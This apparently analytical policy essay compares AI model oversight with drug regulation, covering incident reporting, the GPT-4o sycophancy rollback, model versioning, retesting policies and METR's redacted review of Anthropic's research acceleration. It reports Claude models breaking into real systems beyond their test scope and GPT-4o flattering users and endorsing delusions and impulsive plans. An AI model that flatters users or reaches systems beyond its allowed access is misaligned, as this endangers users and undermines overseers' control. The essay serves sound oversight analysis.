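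The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disruption of infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, and up to 15 days for other harms.

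The false police tip would almost certainly not count under California's definition, because nobody was hurt and the damage was trivial. Claude's four break-ins probably would not count either. Most of Japan's breaches would also fall outside that definition, even if someone proved that a frontier model had carried them out. Under the EU code, a break-in might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, depending on how much damage it did. Hundreds of moderate break-ins can together do a great deal of harm even if none of them reaches the threshold.

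In California, the reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, so a company that first searches its logs in October can report a July incident that month and still be on time. To get faster reports, legislators would also have to require regular searches and set a minimum standard for how thorough they must be. Drug companies have a similar duty to actively monitor their products as well as forward the complaints they receive.

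### A capability that nobody has misused

Gailmard and colleagues are right that testing before release misses harms that depend on how people use a product. But even a perfect reporting system would have no reports of a capability that nobody has yet tried to use.

Time without an incident is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that a model's release would lead to a catastrophic attack once every ten years on average, and that attacks are independent and equally likely at any time. The chance of a year with no attack is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, compared with 100% for a harmless model, so one year without an attack barely distinguishes the two. By the rule of three, regulators would need 30 years without an attack to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in ten years, but developers often replace a model within about a year.

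Hosted models offer some earlier signs. A developer can count the requests its safeguards blocked, such as attempts to get help with a dangerous pathogen, and see whether they are becoming more frequent or more skilled. Such attempts are somewhat like near misses in aviation, which Gailmard and colleagues would also want to collect. But they mainly show what people want from the model. The developer has to test the model to find out whether it could have helped them.

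The break-ins during Anthropic's tests showed that the models could get into real systems, including ones that nobody had set up for practice. But they came to light because testers had told the models to attack something and then lost control of what the models could reach. A safer way to get the same information is to make test results reportable before any harm occurs. California goes a little way in this direction by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, though a drug regulator would expect more than a summary.

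## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a product that changed after testing

A test result describes the version of a model that the testers used, but developers often change a model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users.

### An update that passed its tests

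OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes these updates. OpenAI starts with a base model and trains it on good answers written by people or other models. The model then writes answers, which OpenAI scores using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in less than a year.

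The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably increased the flattery. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the update as improving problem-solving in science and mathematics and making "subtle changes" to how the model responded.

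Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, as well as safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users. It also checked how its models answered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. The automated results were generally good. Staff who specialize in model behavior also talked to the new version, and some of them said it felt slightly off. Flattery was not on their list of things to check, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good scores and the positive response from trial users, and decided to launch the update, a decision it later called wrong.

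The evidence that users were happy came from an A/B test, in which a company gives some users the new version and compares their responses with those of users on the old one. This resembles a small drug trial with a control group. The test failed because OpenAI measured approval, and flattery raises approval. When recreational opioid users give a tampered tablet a high score for liking, the FDA treats the score as a warning, but OpenAI treated a similar score as a reason to release the update. The researchers in the rofecoxib polyp trial avoided this mistake by recording every serious illness.

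### A harm that users could see

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users had complained widely. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could endanger people's mental health. OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update had harmed.

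This harm was discovered in much the same way as a drug reaction, through ordinary use. Flattery was a propensity of the model, so people encountered it without trying to cause it, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The flattery was also easier to notice than rofecoxib's effect on the heart, because many users had talked to the old version the week before and could compare the two. A slower harm, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, would have been harder to spot over a weekend.

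A new dangerous capability in the same update might have gone unnoticed. If the extra training in science had also made GPT-4o much better at diagnosing failed virology experiments, very few of the 500 million users would have asked for such help, and those who did would have been pleased with the answers. The A/B test would have shown nothing unusual, or a few more thumbs-up ratings, and the complaints that exposed the flattery would not have revealed the new capability. OpenAI says it checks "potentially frontier models" for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it did not say whether it ran those checks on this update. A large gain in such abilities was unlikely from an update mainly about personality, and there is no evidence of one.

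Automated monitoring can catch some changes that users do not report. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant only to improve the length of the model's answers, but its monitoring tools detected more flagged content. Such monitoring would reveal a dangerous capability only after someone had started using it, and only if the requests looked suspicious.

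### Which product did the testers test?

A drug's molecule stays the same, so researchers could combine evidence from patients who took rofecoxib in 1999 and in 2004. Carpenter and Ezell call such evidence "commensurable", and note that the same holds for a hip implant. The patients also have to be similar enough, but researchers can at least be sure that the product hasn't changed.

Suppose a developer tests ten successive versions of a model in 3,000 ordinary sessions each, and none of them deletes a file without being asked. If all ten behave alike, the developer can pool the 30,000 sessions and, by the rule of three, put the rate of unrequested deletions below one in 10,000. If the tenth version behaves differently, only its own 3,000 sessions count, and the limit is one in 1,000. A tenth version that deleted files once in every 2,000 sessions would have a 22% chance of passing its test.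 If it passed and the developer pooled the sessions anyway, the published limit would be one fifth of the true rate.

Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why it is hard to say where one AI product ends and another begins. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, can change a model's abilities or behavior. So can scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. A company can also build a new model with nearly the same design and data as an old one, and a regulator might reasonably decide that it is not new. When a test or incident reveals a danger in one system, the regulator has to work out which other systems share it. If a customer modifies a model, the regulator may have full test results for the original but never see the modified version.

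The GPT-4o episode shows how fine the distinctions between versions can be. In less than a week, ChatGPT's users had the old model, then the new model, then the new model with a corrected system prompt, and then the old model again. OpenAI called all of them GPT-4o. A complaint made on the Monday could have been about any of the last three.

A developer can also change how well a model performs without changing the model itself. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems at its standard and light settings, because users preferred faster answers. It accidentally shortened the extended setting too, and restored it on 4 February. Anyone who tested the model at that setting in ChatGPT during those weeks would have given it less time to think than they intended, and could not have known this from the name.

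Sometimes the developer cannot describe the change either. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that it wanted to say exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring such differences in detail was still a research problem.

Drugs can change too. Opana ER contained the same opioid before and after its 2012 redesign, and the new tablet's inactive ingredients damaged the blood of people who injected it. But Endo needed FDA approval for the redesign, so everybody knew there was a new version and when it went on sale. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug law helped create this clarity by defining categories such as the "new molecular entity". A law on AI could similarly require developers to number every released version and record changes to system prompts, tools and thinking time. Investigators could then see which version was involved, although this would not settle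 which versions are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to another.

### Eight months in the life of a trial

An AI product can change quickly, even during a trial. In the Active Site trial, which found no clear effect of AI on novices' success in a biology laboratory, Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as developers released them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | The trial begins, with models including o3 and Claude Opus 4 |
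| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5, and participants can use it |
| 18 August | Participants can use Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 22 August | The trial ends |
| November | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 13 February | OpenAI removes GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5 from ChatGPT |
| 18 February | Hong and colleagues publish the results |

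The product changed during the trial. GPT-5 was available for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. This is like offering patients a second drug in week six of a drug trial. Hong and colleagues sensibly chose to measure what novices could do with the best models available at the time, but as a result their finding can't be attributed to any one model.

The analysis and writing took another 180 days, which is fast for a study of this size. By publication, OpenAI had already retired three of the models from ChatGPT, although developers could still use them through its API. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, partly because people's AI skills and the tools built around AI keep improving. They conclude that policy must be based on repeated measurement.

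A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and may then stay on sale for decades, so a three-year trial can still inform most of its use. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for August 2026. If a trial of o3 had begun at release and run for three years, as the rofecoxib polyp trial was planned to, it would have ended about 20 months after ordinary users lost access to the model. Releases have continued at a similar pace. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and, according to its *Release notes*, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

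The mismatch is worst for studies of people, because they are slow. A developer can repeat a quick hacking test for each version, but by the time a study of how much a model helps people is finished, the developer has usually replaced the model.

### Medicine's answers to changing products

Some medical products change too often for a full trial each time, including devices that use AI, such as software that looks for tumors in chest scans. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA finished its guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. A change outside the plan may need a new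 application.

For the scan reader, the plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner. It could require that, before release, each new version find at least 95% of the tumors in a fixed set of scans that the manufacturer never uses for training.

Even a device that doesn't change needs monitoring after launch, and so does a general AI model. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which researchers keep collecting evidence after launch, because medical practice and patients change.

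A change control plan would probably not have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o. Such a plan only checks a new version against the tests it includes, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery. A manufacturer can list most of what might go wrong with software that reads medical scans, but nobody can do that for a general chatbot. Change control plans suit dangerous capabilities better, because there are only a few to test for. A developer could agree in advance to rerun the same hacking and biology tests on every update, with a fixed token budget and a fixed score that triggers a fuller investigation.

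Flu vaccines change even more regularly. The World Health Organization recommends which strains to include, and manufacturers make a vaccine with those strains by their usual process. Regulators accept the change without another full trial, because there would hardly be time for one in the roughly six months between the February recommendation and the first doses of the northern autumn.

Regulators can accept this because the process and dose stay the same, millions of people have taken earlier versions, and scientists understand how the vaccine works. Manufacturers also test the strength of each batch. The evidence that carries over from year to year is mainly about safety. Effectiveness varies, with American estimates ranging from about 20% in the winter of 2014–15 to about 60% in 2010–11.

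Evidence of safety can also fail to carry over. In April 2010 Australia suspended flu vaccination for young children after a vaccine made by the company CSL caused an unusual number of convulsions with fever. CSL had applied its established process to that year's new strains, and after investigating, it attributed the convulsions to the combination. Like OpenAI with its April update, CSL had combined parts that had each seemed fine. Doctors noticed the problem within weeks because the convulsions were sudden and happened in the vaccinated children themselves.

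### When AI developers test again

AI developers set their own rules for retesting. Anthropic's original policy required tests at least every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and that the delay had allowed better elicitation of the model's abilities. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Testing more often catches changes sooner, but rushed tests are more likely to miss an ability.

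Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires the company to report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly released models. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. For a model that it uses only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days if the model poses a significantly higher risk from misaligned behavior or automated research. The policy does not quantify "significantly". Anthropic may analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

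Comparing a new model with those already analyzed, not just with the last release, stops small improvements from adding up unnoticed. But a system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model, can count as an earlier analysis. If each card covers these risks only briefly and relies on the card before it, the comparison is much less useful.

OpenAI published a revised version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. The revised policy covers every new frontier model, any incremental update that brings unexpectedly large gains in capability, and any existing model if OpenAI changes how people can use it enough to make the earlier findings unreliable, for example by releasing the weights. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every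 sixfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In February 2025 it replaced these figures with a plan to regularly test its most powerful models and any others that might show an exceptional jump in ability.

Triggers based on a judgment of capability are hard to apply because the developer needs to test an update to learn whether it has brought an unexpected gain. Numerical triggers avoid this problem but can be crude, since a small amount of well-chosen training may matter more than a large amount of computing. A reasonable compromise is to run a short, automatic set of dangerous capability tests on every update, including those meant only to change the model's personality, and to follow with full elicitation if any score rises. A regular deadline for retesting is still necessary because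 users' methods improve even when the developer changes nothing.

The developers' policies give the company far more discretion than a change control plan does. A manufacturer agrees on its tests and limits with the FDA before making the change, and that agreement is legally binding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own triggers, interpret them and can revise them. Anthropic's policy was on its fifth version of the year by July 2026.

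### What would justify carrying evidence forward

Instead of repeating the original drug's trials, a company that makes a generic shows that its version delivers nearly the same amount of the drug to the blood. The whole confidence interval for that comparison generally has to fall within 80% to 125% of the original. The company has to show similarity, so a tiny study that found no significant difference would fail.

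AI developers could apply the same standard to a new version, but this would take many runs. If two versions each succeed in a share p of n independent runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n). If the old and new versions each succeed in 20 of 100 hacking runs, the margin is 11 percentage points, so the new version could still be considerably better at hacking. To reduce the margin to five points, the developer would need about 490 runs of each version, even if both again succeeded 20% of the time.

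The larger problem is that no single AI benchmark predicts a model's other behavior the way a blood test predicts a pill's effects. Most of those effects depend on how much of the drug reaches the blood, so two pills that deliver the same amount should have similar effects. Two models with equal hacking scores may still differ in their knowledge of biology or in how readily they flatter people. A match on one ability justifies reusing earlier evidence about that ability and perhaps closely related ones. The case for reusing evidence is stronger if the developer knows what it changed and has reason to think the change is irrelevant. That is easier to argue for a new typeface in the chat window than for more training in science.

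Developers also argue from their experience with earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites that experience as one of several reasons to think its current models are unlikely to have severe hidden flaws in their goals. This resembles the reasoning behind flu vaccines, which are a familiar kind of product made by a familiar process. But the process for training models changes more than the one for making vaccines, and the report lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation. In 2024 Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently predict from its tests how much more dangerous a model would become if scaled up sixfold.

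A test that finds a dangerous capability is a better guide to the next version of a model than a test that finds none. New models are usually more capable, so if one version can break into a practice network, it is prudent to assume that its successor can too until tests show otherwise. If the old version failed, the new one may still succeed. For the same reason, the Active Site trial is weak evidence that the models of late 2026 give novices little help.

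Results from the half of that trial without AI should stay useful for longer, because they do not depend on which models were current. Researchers testing a 2027 model on the same tasks could compare their participants with this group as a rough check, but they would need a new control group for a firm conclusion because the volunteers might differ.

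## METR's assessment of Anthropic: evidence withheld from publication

Retesting each version of a model helps outsiders only if they can learn the results, and a developer may have good reasons to keep some of them private. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, the non-profit that had reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its conclusions in November, but Anthropic kept most of the evidence behind them secret.

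### Why faster research counts as a danger

Most danger thresholds describe something a user might do with a model, such as breaking into a network. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Faster research doesn't directly hurt anyone, but if better models help researchers build still better ones, each generation may arrive faster than the last and leave less time for testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that this process "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

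Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the last. The next three would take six months, three months and six weeks. A three-month safety review would fit easily within the first 12 months, but it would take twice as long as building the fourth generation. Real progress might slow well before then, because training runs take time and chips are scarce.

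### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 employee interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. The assessment was therefore closer to an audit of company records than to a test. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

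Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning ones a computer can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Progress on messier work may have sped up less.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's central estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

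An index like this has no natural unit, unlike a count of heart attacks in a drug trial. A 10-point rise may represent a different amount of progress among strong models than among weak ones, depending on what researchers assume about the difficulty of the tasks. METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and it thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later speed-up look too large.

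Internal access improved the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by released models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models made a lasting change in pace more plausible and raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

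METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, METR's guess implies that AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. The speed-up compared with having no AI at all would be larger, because AI was already helping researchers during the earlier period.

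Staff who voted in informal polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can write code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run.

### Two versions of the August report

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private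 version.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. But readers of the public version could not tell whether Anthropic's estimate was 1.97 or 1.2, so they could not know how close the company thought it was to doubling its speed.

METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models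 rather than what it had observed from current ones.

METR had disagreed with one of Anthropic's risk reports before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey whose size, wording and lack of detail made it weak evidence.

The drug analogy fits this case well because the company produced the evidence and an outsider who saw more of it reached a less reassuring conclusion.

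### What Anthropic removed

Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's work, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

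METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. One of the most serious gaps is the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted. METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or anything else that was holding back progress, which suggests that the acceleration could continue, but Mowshowitz points out that outsiders cannot check this conclusion without the redacted analysis.

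Readers might well interpret the redacted evidence differently if they could see it. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it.

### The fight for the Tamiflu trials

Drug researchers have fought over withheld evidence before. Governments stockpiled Roche's influenza drug Tamiflu in case of a pandemic, and Britain alone spent £424 million on it. Part of the case for stockpiling came from a 2003 article that pooled ten of Roche's trials and reported that the drug cut hospital admissions from 1.7% of patients to 0.7%. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on this article in its 2006 review.

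In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese pediatrician, pointed out that journals had published only two of the ten trials in full. Tom Jefferson and his Cochrane colleagues asked Roche for the rest. Roche offered data under a confidentiality agreement that would have barred the researchers from disclosing even that the agreement existed, and the researchers refused to sign. They wanted the full clinical study reports, which contain the trial plan, methods and detailed results and can run to thousands of pages. In 2013 Roche agreed to release them.

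The Cochrane review that followed in 2014 was much less favorable than the 2003 article. In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no clear reduction in hospital admissions and estimated that the drug caused vomiting in about one in 22 treated adults. In 2015, other researchers, funded by Roche, reanalyzed the trials and found fewer admissions among patients with confirmed influenza. Once the evidence was released, people outside Roche could debate what it showed, though the dispute was not settled.

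The FDA examined Roche's data in a closed review years before Cochrane saw it, and did not allow the company to claim that Tamiflu prevented the complications of influenza. Governments still kept buying the drug partly to prevent those complications. A reviewer's access to the evidence is of limited use if decision-makers rely on someone else's summary.

Unlike Jefferson's team, METR accepted a restriction on publishing evidence, though its terms were better because it could tell readers about the redactions. Whether accepting was reasonable depends on what publication could cause. A full report on Tamiflu could embarrass Roche, help a rival drug company or, if carelessly edited, expose patients' private information, but it could not spread influenza. A full report on a dangerous AI capability might show someone how to use it, and one on faster AI research might show a competitor how to speed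 up too.

### The bird-flu papers

Biologists have faced a closer version of this problem. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced an H5 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The natural H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent his results to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

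That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US government advisory panel, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, to reduce the risk of misuse. Many influenza researchers objected that health officials needed the details to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. The panel wanted those officials to get the details privately, but governments had no workable system for sharing them only with the right people.

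The panel reconsidered in March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers and Fouchier had clarified that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had feared. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months. No known attack has used them, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, since very few people could have carried one out.

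The dispute supports Anthropic's basic position that some evidence is too dangerous to publish, even when it is sound and important. But in that dispute, people outside the two laboratories made the recommendation, gave their reasons in public and changed their minds when they learned more. In METR's case, Anthropic decided what to remove, even though it was the company under review.

### Could the redactions hide something embarrassing?

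Anthropic's reason for the redactions is consistent with its view of the danger. If fast AI research at Anthropic is risky, helping other developers catch up could speed up the race further. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business. In a letter to a committee of the British Parliament, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) described the missing information as both "highly commercially sensitive" and able to accelerate other developers. An outsider cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

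There is some evidence that Anthropic was not simply hiding bad news. It let METR publish the doubling estimate and the criticism of the August report, which were probably the most awkward findings. White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. It is also not obvious which result would embarrass an AI company. A finding of rapid progress might alarm regulators but please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

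The August report is more troubling. Anthropic said privately that it might have exceeded a factor of two, but the public version gave readers a more definite and more reassuring statement. The private remark contained no research method, so publishing it probably would not have helped a competitor much. Mowshowitz was impressed by how much Anthropic disclosed in that report, but his praise in *Anthropic Risk Report* was conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst of it.

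A sensible rule would make methods easier to withhold than results. A rival could use a description of a new training technique, but would gain much less from a confidence interval. The division is imperfect, because a result can show rivals that an approach is worth trying. The secrecy could also expire. Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so many technical details from October 2026 may be of little use to them by the end of 2027. Publishing those details then would be too late to affect decisions about the current models, but would show whether Anthropic had been honest about its reasons for withholding them.

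### Who should see the evidence?

One remedy is to give outside reviewers full access and let them publish their conclusions, and Anthropic has moved in this direction. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it planned to give evaluators employee-like access. By October it had given six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

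Readers then have to trust the reviewer, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they should not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR's criticism of the February and August reports is decent evidence that it will publish findings its host dislikes, but it does not address Anthropic's power to end the review. A drug company that wants to sell its drug has no such power over an FDA review.

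Marked redactions are useful because they show readers where they are relying on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, these companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This gives readers more reason to rely on the published argument than they have with the November assessment.

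A report can leave out evidence without any redaction marks to show it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February report, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the report relied substantially on evidence that outsiders could not see, including internal tests and the staff survey.

Drug regulation offers a way to limit the company's control over redactions. In 2016 the European Medicines Agency began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with applications for new drugs. The companies propose what to remove as commercially confidential, and the agency accepts or rejects each proposal. An AI regulator could do the same if its staff understood the research well enough to judge what would help a competitor or an attacker.

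The classified testing process that the US government ordered in June 2026 keeps even more from the public. Secrecy helps in testing hacking ability because officials can record exactly how a model broke into a system without giving attackers instructions, and developers cannot train their models on test tasks they have never seen. Government testers also have no shares or sales that depend on the results.

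The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the testing process covers. The agency breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it may see a capable hacking model as an asset. If the results stay classified, outside researchers cannot find mistakes in the tests, and voters cannot tell whether officials ignored a warning. The process covers hacking, so it would not have revealed how fast Anthropic's research was progressing.

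Anthropic could show the evidence to legislators in confidence instead of publishing it. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the company. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic in November for METR's unredacted assessment. White refused on 4 December, though she accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied that day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.
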